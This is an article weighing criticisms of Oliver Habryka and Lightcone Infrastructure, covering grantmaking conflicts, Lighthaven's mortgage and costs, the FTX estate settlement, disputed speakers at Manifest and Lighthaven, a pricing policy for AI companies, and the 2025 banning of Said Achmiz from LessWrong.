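# Criticisms of Oliver Habryka and Lightcone Infrastructure, and Habryka's replies

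## Habryka's roles, Lightcone's funding and the cost of Lighthaven

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It serves the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around the web forum LessWrong, and people who worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Habryka has led LessWrong since about 2017, when it relaunched. Before that he ran conferences for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish work on keeping AI systems under control, and Lighthaven, a former hotel it turned into a conference campus.

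In 2022 Lightcone had three big funders. One was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advises Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures on grants. The third was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants, mostly of the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. FTX went bankrupt that November, Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, and individual donors now cover much of the cost.

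Lightcone asks for those donations in very long posts on LessWrong, and Habryka answers questions about money in the comments. Many readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum, which has used Lightcone's code since 2019, are donors, customers or former colleagues. So the arguments about Lightcone happen on those two sites, and Habryka administers LessWrong. On 2 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a past donor who was just starting a writing residency at Lighthaven, published *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. He warned people to be careful in dealing with Habryka and called Lightcone's spending high.

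### Giving grants and receiving them

Habryka helps make grants in the same small field where Lightcone raises money. In Lightcone's late-2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he wrote that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time over the previous five years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund for work on long-term risks. He still held that role at the end of 2025. Between 2019 and 2024 Lightcone also built the S-Process, the software and algorithms SFF uses to combine the judgements of many independent evaluators into a set of grants. By late 2024 Lightcone had run its own grant round, Lightspeed Grants. In 2025 it took in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which members of the LTFF had founded.

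Over the same years Lightcone received grants from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and about $4 million from FTX, all of it in 2022. In 2023, after FTX collapsed, SFF gave again and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. In mid-2025 Lightcone received money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF.

Habryka wrote in late 2024 that building funding systems that then fund Lightcone is "ripe with potential concerns about corruption and bad incentives". He had therefore not felt comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, and Lightcone had never applied to the LTFF or the EA Infrastructure Fund because of his seat on the LTFF. He was confident that both funds would otherwise have rated Lightcone well, so on his account the grantmaking work cost Lightcone money.

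Samin's post does not address grantmaking. A reader of the late-2024 fundraiser did question Habryka about his conflict of interest, but thought it looked modest by EA standards. The reader pointed out that the EA Infrastructure Fund already gave to other organisations under its own parent charity. Habryka disagreed and called the conflict "about as strong of a COI as I've seen". Caleb Parikh worked on both funds. If Parikh turned Lightcone down at one, Habryka could retaliate at the other by voting against projects that Parikh liked, and nobody could easily rule that threat out.

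The Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy that added to a general one on direct financial and professional ties, sorted conflicts of interest into those a manager must disclose to the other managers, those the fund must publish alongside the grant, and those that block a grant. One manager said that in practice, anyone with a possible conflict noted it beside the application in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that person should sit out the vote. Until then they had always agreed with the person's own assessment, so the check looks rather weak, though any manager could also veto a grant. When discussing the draft, Habryka favoured generous disclosure and sparing use of recusal.

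SFF is stricter. Habryka estimates that about half of its evaluators have had to recuse themselves from recommending money to Lightcone, usually because they are friends with Lightcone staff, and this reduces the amount Lightcone gets.

Two of Lightcone's funding sources fit badly with Habryka's defence. Lightcone helped to build SFF's funding system and is funded through it, which is the situation he described as ripe for corruption. This seems tolerable, because writing the software doesn't give Lightcone a vote and the recusals are a real safeguard. The 2025 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund is harder to reconcile with his defence. In late 2024 Habryka had called the conflict of interest in such a grant as strong as any he had seen, and he was still on the LTFF when the grant came. In its December 2025 fundraiser, Lightcone thanks the fund warmly and expects no repeat under the fund's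 new leadership, but doesn't explain why the earlier objection no longer applied. A recusal or a change of duties may well be the reason.

The stakes could also grow, because Habryka expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to start giving away billions of dollars a year, and he wanted Lightcone to build some of the systems for directing donations on that scale.

### Jaan Tallinn as donor and lender

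Tallinn is SFF's main funder and also holds the mortgage on Lighthaven. The mortgage is $20 million, which covered the full $16.5 million Lightcone paid for the hotel and about $3.5 million of building work. The interest is 5 percent, or $1 million a year.

Lightcone could not comfortably pay the interest due in November 2024 and negotiated a delay until the following March. It then made the payment with help from the mid-2025 grants. One of these came from SFF, so in effect Tallinn's philanthropy probably covered part of Lightcone's debt to him.

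Tallinn lent the full price of a building, has waited for his interest and keeps donating, which can be read as subsidising Lightcone. But he is also a creditor with a claim on the campus, and Habryka has written that missing the two payments due in 2025 would have meant "something close to bankruptcy". The theory that Tallinn steers Lightcone, or LessWrong, through the loan is conjecture. The published record shows the size of the debt and one act of leniency, but no instance of Tallinn using the loan to get his way.

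### What the campus cost

When Lightcone Infrastructure announced on the EA Forum that Lighthaven was open for bookings, a commenter asked whether buying it was morally different from buying Wytham Abbey. The charity Effective Ventures had bought Wytham Abbey, an English manor house, for effective altruism events and had been mocked a good deal for it. The commenter suspected that the difference was mostly one of image, because English country houses look extravagant, people associate Effective Ventures with frugality, and Lightcone had talked about its campus early and on its own terms. One person replied that they agreed openness mattered a lot. Another doubted that the community had ever reached a settled view against the manor house.

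In the comments on the late-2024 fundraiser, Habryka tried to answer the separate question of whether Lighthaven was worth the money.

He put the total for renovations at $7 million to $8 million. About $3.5 million of it came out of Tallinn's mortgage. Another $1.2 million, oddly filed under renovation, bought the building next door, which Lightcone owns outright. (Without that purchase the figure comes close to the $6 million that the fundraiser itself gives.) The remaining $3 million or so came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. Operating losses up to then added about $1.5 million. Had Lightcone stayed in its old rented offices, it would have spent about $2 million over the same period. So:

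$3M donated for renovation + $1.5M of losses − $2M of rent saved = $2.5M

That $2.5 million is Habryka's estimate of the move's net cost, before any rise in property prices. He assumed that the campus is worth the $20 million Lightcone owes on it. He acknowledged that most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only $15 million. He thought $20 million was a more reasonable middle figure because Lightcone had shown that the site works as a conference venue, but he granted that reasonable people could disagree. At $15 million the net cost would be $7.5 million, so the estimate depends more on the valuation than on anything else.

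Habryka also conceded that the timing was lucky. In hindsight he thought Lighthaven would have made sense without FTX, but nobody would have funded it without the appetite for risk that FTX money created. Water damage and mould had already pushed the renovation to the expensive end of his estimates.

### Where the money went in 2025

Samin wrote that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends, and that "it shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars" to keep the site running and moderated, or even to add features with volunteers' help. He did not hold this view strongly. Habryka called the first claim false, saying that most of Lightcone's spending goes on LessWrong and that the other projects come much closer to paying for themselves. In the same thread he told another sceptic that the expected net spending on Lighthaven was about 10 percent of the budget.

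The accounts in the December 2025 fundraiser are detailed enough to test this.

| 2025 | Expenses | Revenue | Paid from donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven, with that year's interest | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and all other projects | at least $1.7M | – | about $1.7M |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0M | – | $1.0M |
| Total | at least $6.3M | – | $3.1M |

Excluding deferred interest, which belongs to the year before, Lighthaven accounted for about two thirds of Lightcone's gross spending. After customer payments, donors had to cover $0.4 million for Lighthaven, or 19 percent of Lightcone's net spending of $2.1 million. Habryka's figure of 10 percent falls between two other measures, since $0.4 million is 13 percent of all the donations spent that year and about 8 percent of gross spending. About $300,000 of Lighthaven's costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied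 for an exemption that would bring a refund.

Including the deferred interest, which is a cost of Lighthaven, brings the campus's share of the $3.1 million that donors provided to $1.4 million, or 45 percent. A substantial part of what people gave to Lightcone in 2025 to support the website therefore went toward the mortgage.

LessWrong's cost is a little harder to determine, because the $1.7 million also covers work such as the website for AI 2027, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. In late 2024 Habryka put LessWrong at over $1 million a year, including about $800,000 for four people's labour and $120,000 for servers. If 2025 was similar, the site made up about a fifth of gross spending, and Samin's first claim is correct. The same amount is about half of the $2.1 million covered by ordinary donations, so Habryka's "most" is roughly right on net figures but wrong on gross ones.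 Neither Samin nor Habryka specified whether he meant gross or net.

Net cost is generally more useful to a donor than gross cost. If a conference organiser pays Lightcone $100,000 and Lightcone spends it on cleaners and heating, donors lose nothing. But net figures don't show the risk. In its late-2024 fundraiser, Lightcone projected that Lighthaven would break even in 2025, with costs and revenue of $2.6 million each. Revenue was $0.6 million higher than projected, and costs were $1 million higher. In 2024, both had been about $800,000 above plan. A venue that turns over more than $3 million can make a large loss from a modest error, and a training programme that brought in about $1.2 million in 2025 was due to move out.

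In late 2024, one donor gave $500 but held back more because they feared Lighthaven would drag LessWrong down with it. Habryka answered that LessWrong was the bigger drain on funds. A colleague was more cautious, and calculated that just under half of the coming year's donations would go to Lighthaven once deferred interest and a share of staff time were included. That estimate turned out to be close. Several readers asked Lightcone to let donors fund only one project. Habryka replied that earmarking would mean little because the same generalist staff work on everything. The two projects are so closely tied that Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down, start selling Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's archive if the December 2025 fundraiser brought in less than $1.4 million.

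Samin's second claim is about what a forum ought to cost, which no set of accounts can settle. Habryka wrote that there was "zero chance" of running LessWrong for long on less than $200,000 a year, even if a volunteer bore the cost as lost income, and that a skeleton crew would need at least $300,000. Lightcone spends far more than either figure, and the difference pays for development, which Habryka defends by citing the site's history. The original LessWrong kept its servers and moderators but had little technical work done on it, missed the shift to mobile phones, and declined. He expected the same to happen again within three or four years if development slowed greatly. His argument is fair, but it rests on a single case and doesn't show that every project was worth doing. Habryka himself reported that a rewrite of the site's code had taken eight staff-months and divided his staff.

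One reader worked out that Lightcone spent about $230,000 per core employee and suggested halving salaries. Habryka replied that this figure included insurance, payroll tax, food and office space, and that Lightcone's policy was to pay about 70 percent of an industry salary. He said Lightcone had already halved pay, on average, for the previous six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000.

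### The FTX estate's claim

After FTX collapsed, the lawyers managing its bankruptcy sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that then housed Lightcone, for about $5 million paid during 2022. They wanted to recover money for FTX's customers and other creditors. American bankruptcy law lets such lawyers reclaim some payments made shortly before a collapse, even from a charity that has since spent the money on its charitable work. A Guardian article made the claim widely known in June 2024.

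Habryka disputed the idea that Lightcone still held $5 million of FTX's money or had bought the hotel with it. He wrote on the EA Forum that about $4 million had come as grants, mostly for LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the old offices, and that Lightcone had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX failed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had made for the hotel purchase. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, before the title company holding the deposit had returned it. Habryka said Lightcone never owned that money, and he later reported that FTX's bankruptcy estate had recovered it.

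If that account is accurate, FTX paid none of the purchase price. It was still connected to the deal, since its cash secured the purchase for a time and, as Habryka acknowledged, it had urged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

The complaint also alleged that Lightcone had ignored the estate's attempts to contact it in 2023. Commenters were surprised, because Habryka had been so outspoken about effective altruism's part in the FTX disaster, and one asked why he had not given the money back. Habryka admitted not answering some of the messages. He said he had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and every candidate had told him to wait. He had come to think this advice was mistaken, and said that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel much guilt over his own decision.

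Habryka wrote that none of the money was left to return. Lightcone ran out of cash in early 2023 and asked Open Philanthropy for funds to repay creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. With no backer for the full amount, Lightcone offered the estate roughly $700,000, most of what it had, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. In *habryka's quick takes*, Habryka noted that Effective Ventures' American arm, by contrast, had asked a court to approve repaying everything it received in 2022, a total of $22.5 million. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was providing the money.

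The case ended in a settlement by late 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, which together with the recovered deposit gave the estate a little over half of what it had claimed. Legal fees were an additional expense, equal to about 15 percent of what FTX had given. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. This arrangement was still in effect in December 2025, when Lightcone applied for SFF to match donations at 25 percent and got 12.5 percent.

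## Whom Lighthaven hosts

Critics have also objected to some of the speakers at Lighthaven. How far Lightcone is responsible for a speaker depends on whose event it was. Lightcone picks the guests for the few events it runs itself, such as LessOnline, a festival for people who write on the internet. It also rents to tenants who choose their own speakers. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* offered lower prices for "projects we think are good for the world". It said Lightcone would also rent to a wide variety of other people to cover running costs, at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day.

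Tenants don't have complete freedom, because Lightcone can keep out their guests. It keeps a list of people it bans from the campus and shares it with event organisers. Samin says he is now on the list.

### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Manifold, a company that runs a prediction-market website, and Manifund, a charity that makes grants, organise it. In June 2024 they held it at Lighthaven shortly after LessOnline, with a "summer camp" in between. Many people came to all three.

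In the Guardian article that publicised the FTX estate's claim that month, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston also linked several Lighthaven guests to racism or eugenics. They objected to the writer Razib Khan because he had written for anti-immigration magazines, and to the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly because he supports genetic enhancement of embryos. They described the economist Robin Hanson as misogynistic.

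Critics of the article found many mistakes, and the Guardian corrected at least one. The article described Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, as effective altruists, which they say they are not. It called Lighthaven a walled and surveilled compound, though it is an old inn with a fence. It also lumped together people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it. Habryka replied with a Twitter thread about the worst factual errors, though none of these corrections changes who was on the guest list.

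In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee called the article flawed but agreed that the events had given a platform to many problematic people. The attendee counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest who were interested in eugenics or "human biodiversity", a term for the claim that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. A member of Lightcone's team said there were more than 70 invited speakers over the ten days, so the eight were about a tenth of the total.

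The attendee was more troubled by the crowd these guests attracted. Some people mentioned an interest in "demographics", or used a slur, to see whether strangers would welcome talk about race. The attendee gave few specific examples, for fear of being identified, which makes the account hard to check, but other people's reports support parts of it. Isa, a Black attendee, walked past someone asking the commentator Richard Hanania why minorities do so badly in so many fields. One of the organisers later granted that their choice of speakers had probably drawn some people who wanted to argue about race. Both attendees enjoyed the festival overall, and the pseudonymous one saw no strong evidence that Lightcone had done anything wrong.

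In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Austin Chen (2024) told readers to be angry with him, not Lighthaven, because he had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom attendees would enjoy meeting. Hanania, who has renounced his earlier involvement with white nationalism, had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and defended prediction markets to an American regulator. Anomaly had impressed Chen with a talk on screening embryos. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful, but he cared more about whether speakers had something to add than whether they had anything embarrassing in their past.

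Chen also admitted that a couple of months beforehand the organisers had worried about having too many controversial guests. A speaker had already withdrawn in 2023 over Hanania's invitation, and the organiser replied in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) that he had not made the decision lightly. For 2024 Chen tried to balance the guest list by adding people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he later thought he could have gone further.

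### Who stays away

Adding gentler guests does not answer the main objection because, as one EA Forum commenter put it, people care about the absolute number of racists at an event, not their share. If you go to the same festival as Hanania, your friends will infer that you think he is acceptable company, however many pleasant people are also there, so people who would find that intolerable stay away.

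Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, wrote that he would normally be very keen on Manifest but stays away because of guests like Hanania. His main evidence was a tweet in which Hanania called "these people" animals, which Wildeford took to mean Black people. Hanania told another commenter that he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, and readers disagreed about whether to believe him. Isa almost stayed away too, and thought it completely reasonable for other Black people to do so. In response to such concerns, Chen cited a feedback score of 9.0 out of 10. That is good evidence that attendees had a good time, but it doesn't include the views of people who stayed away.

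There is a serious case for leaving the guest list to the organisers. Any list will put some people off, so the organisers had to decide whom they would rather lose. Richard Ngo, who had attended LessOnline, argued that a community which excludes people for breaking taboos also loses original thinkers, and that the list of taboos tends to grow because appealing to one is an easy way to win an argument. The blogger TracingWoodgrains had valued arguing with Hanania, and preferred that Wildeford stay at home rather than use his reputation to keep Hanania out.

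The member of Lightcone's team who had counted the speakers defended the venue, writing that Lightcone had rented to a paying customer and given it wide freedom to choose speakers. This team member often cringed at guests like Hanania and thought Lighthaven should have some limits, though looser ones than most venues. Someone at Lightcone, apparently Habryka, stated the principle more starkly during the same dispute, writing that there was a substantial chance Lighthaven would host retreats for the teams at AI companies that make models more powerful. He or she condemned hardly anyone's actions more than those teams' actions, but still thought it right to rent to them.

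On this view, renting someone a room does not mean approving of them. That is a decent answer to the charge that Lightcone endorsed Hanania, but it does not address the objection of people like Wildeford, who stay away regardless of who owns the building. It is also a weaker defense for Lightcone than for a hotel chain, because Lightcone sets its prices partly by how much good it thinks a project does, which makes a discount a mild endorsement. Calling Manifest a paying customer does not show whether it paid the full rate or got a discount.

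*Responses to Manifest are not about Manifest*, another EA Forum post, suggests a compromise in which Hanania could attend but would not be listed as a special guest. Hanania gave no talk in 2024. As a special guest, he got a place on the website, a different badge and an invitation to a dinner. Taking those away would have done almost nothing to limit free discussion at the festival, and Ngo's argument doesn't really count against it. This seems to be the best of the proposals, though adopting it was up to Manifest, not its landlord.

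Lightcone announced the 2024 LessOnline as its own conference in *A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet* and listed the writers who would attend, so it cannot hold a tenant responsible for the guests. The pseudonymous attendee's count of eight combines LessOnline and Manifest without a breakdown, so Lightcone's own share of the blame could be anything from small to considerable. It is unclear whether LessOnline's guests drew the same complaint in later years. In November 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that Lighthaven had hosted plenty of problematic speakers besides Sam Altman, but named none of them.

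### Sam Altman at Lighthaven

Altman runs OpenAI, which many of Lightcone's supporters regard as one of the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe. He spoke at Lighthaven during the Progress Conference, at the organisers' invitation. In the comments on *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka defended the invitation itself, whereas his colleague had said of Manifest that the tenant chose the speaker. Habryka thought it good to invite people like Altman to such events, and said he would of course want Altman at important diplomatic meetings. He hoped Lighthaven would help people talk to each other, including many he believes are harming the world.

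One commenter thought it was almost always bad to invite Altman, and accused him of lying to people, manipulating them, and stealing OpenAI from the nonprofit that had controlled it. The commenter argued that someone who abuses good faith can do a lot of damage at a friendly conference, where most people assume good faith, and that anyone who behaved that way should expect to be shunned. The commenter had assumed that the conference invited Altman naively and that Lightcone merely failed to object, and thought worse of Lightcone after learning that Habryka approved.

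Habryka and the commenter disagree less than it seems, since the commenter allowed that it might be worth inviting Altman to a negotiation where everyone was already suspicious of everyone else. They differ over whether a conference resembles such a negotiation. Habryka's argument is strongest for meetings where people can press Altman on what his company is doing. It is weaker for a speaking slot, which also gives him an audience and some prestige.

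### A price for AI companies

In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, the first version of his post, Samin (2025) also wrote that Habryka had said, in a conversation about future bookings, that Lightcone would be fine with AI companies using Lighthaven to recruit people for work on making AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price "as a tax".

Habryka called this "technically true" but said everything depended on the size of the tax. The company might pay three or four times the usual price, or more. At a high enough price, he argued, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained from the event. Even someone opposed in principle to helping AI companies should therefore, in his view, want Lightcone to accept the booking.

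A commenter reasonably objected that a company willing to pay must at least believe it is coming out ahead. Suppose a company brings 200 recruits and staff for three days. At $250 per person per day, the top of the price range Lightcone first advertised, the usual bill would be $150,000, and four times that is $600,000. A company that understands its own interests will pay $600,000 only if it expects the event to be worth more. Lightcone can name a price so high that the company would lose by accepting, but then the company will usually say no, and nobody gains or loses anything.

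The same commenter thought a sensible rule might be to set the tax so high that the deal isn't worthwhile for the company. Habryka answered that his policy allowed for that, since he had said only that Lightcone would agree at some price. He guessed that in practice some prices would be acceptable to both sides. If he is right, most companies that book will expect to benefit, and his claim that they would lose money will hold only when they misjudge the deal.

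A better argument for the policy is that Lightcone might do more good with the money than the company does harm with the event. The surcharge in the example is $450,000, slightly more than Lighthaven cost donors in 2025, excluding deferred interest. A single booking could therefore pay for a year of the campus's losses.

But ordinary hotels can host a recruiting event for far less. A company that pays four times the usual price presumably wants something only Lighthaven can offer, most likely access to the people around it and the appearance of being accepted by them, which are the things critics least want Lightcone to sell.

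### What donors thought they were funding

Samin's complaint was partly about what donors had been led to expect. Lighthaven's website describes the venue as dedicated to events that help people think better and "improve humanity's long-term trajectory". He wrote that some of his friends had donated on that understanding and regretted it when they heard about the policy on AI companies. Samin somewhat regretted his own donation, made as thanks for the use of the venue. He compared it to giving money to a nice Marriott hotel that hosted effective altruism conferences but would also take bookings from people building dangerous AI.

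When Habryka questioned this, Samin said he was basing it on two people. Habryka invited him to run a survey and predicted that almost every donor would accept some trade in which Lightcone gives an AI company a tiny benefit and the donors keep their money for other good causes. He said he would be extremely surprised if Samin's friends were typical.

Habryka is probably right that most donors would accept some such trade, since few people would refuse to do a tiny harm however much they were paid. But he had no survey either, and donors who would accept the trade at some price may still disagree a great deal about how high that price should be. A $600,000 fee for a recruiting event is also very different from a fortune for a negligible favour.

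His answer also doesn't settle whether Lightcone had adequately disclosed its rental policy. Lightcone had not hidden the policy, since it said when it opened the campus that it would rent to all sorts of people, and the comment about retreats for AI companies was public by 2024. But someone who read only the mission statement on the website was unlikely to guess it. Habryka now says openly that Lightcone will host almost any event for a price, sometimes a very high one, and he asked donors who object to tell him. Samin wrote that he wouldn't feel bad about giving money to support LessWrong as a thank-you, though earmarking a gift that way would mean little.

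## Moderation of LessWrong

Habryka has more direct control over LessWrong than over the guest list at Lighthaven, because he deals with the site's users directly rather than through a tenant. Most moderation there is mild. A moderator leaves a comment warning someone or asking them to change course, and ideally the process takes ten minutes. If that fails, moderators can limit how often the person may comment, or ban them. Authors with 50 karma, the score that comes from other users' votes, can bar a commenter from their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 can also do so on their posts that reach the front page.

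Hard cases go to Habryka. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he described the site's traditional arrangement as "unilateral dictatorship" by the head administrator. He had considered recruiting independent judges but decided against it, reasoning that good ones would be expensive and that, in his experience, panel members do a poor job because they have little stake in the result. He also wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible, who might change his mind on the spot.

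A user who still disagrees can leave or try to get Habryka fired. Getting him fired would mean persuading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, to appoint another head moderator, or persuading Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. Habryka admits that the process for firing him is less clear than he would like. Nobody else hears appeals against individual decisions.

### Eight years of warnings

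Said Achmiz is a prolific commenter who asks authors for definitions and examples and tells them when the answers don't satisfy him. He also built ReadTheSequences, which hosts LessWrong's founding essays, and GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the forum.

In 2017 a moderator told Achmiz to change his behaviour or face a ban. He replied that the tact they wanted would take more effort than the site was worth to him. He carried on, and nobody banned him. In 2018 another moderator, Ben Pace, gave him an official warning for making authors work hard to explain themselves without making a similar effort himself. A second warning would have brought a month's suspension.

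In the next big case, in 2023, Achmiz fell out with Duncan Sabien, a popular essayist on how rationalists should argue. Sabien barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts, then published an attack on critics like Achmiz, who could not reply in the comments. Raymond Arnold, another of the site's moderators, wrote the ruling. He said both men were among the users who drew the most complaints. He thought they obeyed explicit rules, but that each was trying to be a good citizen of "another country" that LessWrong had chosen not to be.

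Arnold suspended Achmiz and Sabien, allowing them two comments each, until they promised to change, accepted a technical limit or agreed to stop commenting on other people's posts. Achmiz ended up with a limit of three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold was less sure what to do about Sabien, who wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day. He told Sabien to behave as if moderators would not step in. He also thought it "sketchy" to bar critics from posts that try to set norms for everyone.

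Habryka thought Achmiz behaved better for a while after the rate limit. In the summer of 2025, another author barred Achmiz from his posts. Achmiz complained on his own page, where, by Habryka's account, Achmiz and others called the author a coward. On 22 August, Habryka banned Achmiz for three years.

### Habryka's case for the ban

Habryka's announcement begins by describing two ways a forum can go bad. In one, people sneer, tearing things down without saying what is wrong with them. In the other, which he named after LinkedIn, people protect each other's reputations and nobody says anything critical. Habryka thought Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from the LinkedIn problem but pushed it towards sneering, which worried him more.

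He then described a typical argument with Achmiz. Achmiz posts a short question or criticism that seems to imply the author has done something wrong. The author writes a long reply, which Achmiz dismisses as inadequate. After another round or two the author asks what standard Achmiz is applying, and he denies passing judgement at all. The author gives up, feels disliked and may never post again.

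Habryka guessed that answering a criticism well takes about five times as long as writing it, so one persistent critic can wear out almost any author. He said that tone of voice and reputation keep this in check in a mathematics department, but a forum keeps getting new readers who haven't seen the critic's past behavior. He added that after a few replies only moderators and a handful of very active users still vote, which gives authors a false picture of what the site's users think. He doesn't look at vote data, though, and said he wasn't confident about this.

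Habryka thought ignoring Achmiz would not work, because Achmiz had written in 2020 that authors must always answer requests for clarification, and that readers should take silence as a sign of ignorance. Moderators had told Achmiz that this was not the site's view, but most authors would never see that.

Habryka also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. To deter an offence, the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed what the offender gains. If moderators catch veiled aggression one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. A commenter pointed out that offences which are hard to detect also produce more false accusations, and Habryka agreed that he had left this out. The omission is large because veiled aggression depends on what readers think a comment implies.

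Habryka's main example is a 2018 argument under a post by Benjamin Hoffman (Benquo) about teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." When Hoffman asked what he thought they meant, Achmiz said they were simply contradictory. He later disputed whether Hoffman's explanation of yeast would let anyone make decent cider. That is a real objection to a post about practical knowledge, but "Hm" leaves the author to work out the objection. The example therefore supports Habryka's point about effort better than his claim that Achmiz was trying to punish people.

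Habryka estimated that he had spent "around one hundred hours almost every year" for about seven years trying to turn Achmiz into a good commenter. The four longest threads he lists run to about 192,000 words, so a very large number of hours is believable. But those threads cluster in a few years, so "almost every year" must rest on work that the public can't see. Achmiz replied that moderators had started most of those threads and kept them going. If so, some of the hours resulted from how the moderators chose to handle him.

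The announcement also sets precedents for other users:

- People are partly responsible for the subtext that many readers find in their comments, and moderators may act on a comment's "vibe" without explaining exactly where it comes from.
- Nobody should try to win arguments by outlasting the other side. Someone who asks a great many questions that moderators find of little value is probably doing harm.
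- Building things that help LessWrong buys extra tolerance. Habryka wrote that it lets you be "a bit more of a dick, for longer".

The first of these is hard to follow because a user can't always tell what others will read into a question. Habryka expected few people besides Achmiz to be affected, and gave him two weeks to reply to the announcement.

### What Achmiz and Hoffman disputed

Achmiz objected that the first paragraph, in which Habryka describes trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to comment, presented a disagreement about norms as Achmiz's failure to understand. Achmiz said he could equally claim to have spent years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum. Habryka replied that he would have no problem with that claim, because he had written "by my lights" to mark his own statement as a personal judgement.

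That deals with the wording, but Achmiz is right about what happened. He had told the moderators in 2017 that changing wasn't worth it to him, which is a refusal and doesn't suggest he had misunderstood.

Achmiz also denied that he had refused to do much "cognitive labor" in the argument with Hoffman. He had written more than a dozen further comments there, totaling nearly 6,000 words, and Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time. In private messages to Hoffman in 2018, Habryka said he liked only that comment and thought the rest did more harm than good. So Habryka already had a low opinion of the thread in 2018, though his later description of it was unfair.

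Hoffman published those messages in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), about a month before the ban. He had heard that Habryka was privately citing the 2018 argument as a major reason Hoffman no longer used LessWrong, and he said this was untrue. He blamed the moderators more, who had tried to mediate a separate conflict between him and Sabien as if the substance of the disagreement didn't matter. Hoffman's memory was hazy too. He first said that Achmiz might have been the final straw, but withdrew this after learning that he had written 21 more posts over the next two years.

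Habryka replied that he had been speaking in a long private conversation and had only guessed that Achmiz played a "non-trivial role", though he stood by the guess. The public announcement makes the narrower claim that Hoffman gave up on the thread in frustration and planned to delete similar comments in future, and Hoffman's messages confirm this.

The announcement also quotes Hoffman calling Achmiz annoying, rude and lacking a sense of proportion. It leaves out the preceding lines, where Hoffman says a ban would be "stupid", though not exactly wrong. It also leaves out his view that plenty of less irritating people do the site more harm. Habryka acknowledged in the comments that Hoffman had not favoured a ban.

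### Did Achmiz drive authors away?

In a footnote, Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not posting or commenting. Achmiz said that no such example had ever held up. Habryka then found an example in which Sabien had told Achmiz that he kept an essay off LessWrong "because of you, specifically". When asked what a "top author" was, Habryka said it was roughly someone he considered among the 50 or 100 active authors who contributed most.

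In June 2025 Habryka listed several authors he believed Achmiz discouraged, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Zack M. Davis, a long-time LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, looked into both cases for his 18,000-word essay *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (30 May 2026). Alexander told Davis that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander around 2019. Alexander didn't remember this, but said he basically trusted Habryka. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression had "flipped entirely to become positive" once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

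There is better evidence that people disliked Achmiz's comments. Several established users said so publicly, though one of them opposed a site-wide ban and another had warmed to him by 2024. In 2023 Arnold recalled complaints from seven users with more than 2,000 karma, one of whom blamed Achmiz for their own departure. Nobody outside the team can check those complaints. The public record therefore shows that Achmiz was a widely disliked commenter and that one prominent author clearly withheld work because of him, which falls short of "many top authors".

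Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis answered that if Achmiz threatened the site's survival, prominent authors ought to have complained, so it matters whether they did.

### Did the ban betray the site's values?

Davis argues more broadly that the ban contradicts what Habryka says LessWrong is for. The announcement endorses the principle that "Every individual owns their own judgment of you", and that an author's hurt feelings don't entitle him to silence critics, but it bans Achmiz largely because of how his judgements affect authors. Davis denies that criticism is a punishment. He thinks people can fairly object to a comment because it is false or irrelevant, but not because it makes them feel bad. He complains that Habryka spends little time on whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct.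 He also recalls that Habryka relaunched LessWrong as a single place where the scattered rationalist community could talk, so he finds it strange to tell a member of 15 years that there are plenty of other websites.

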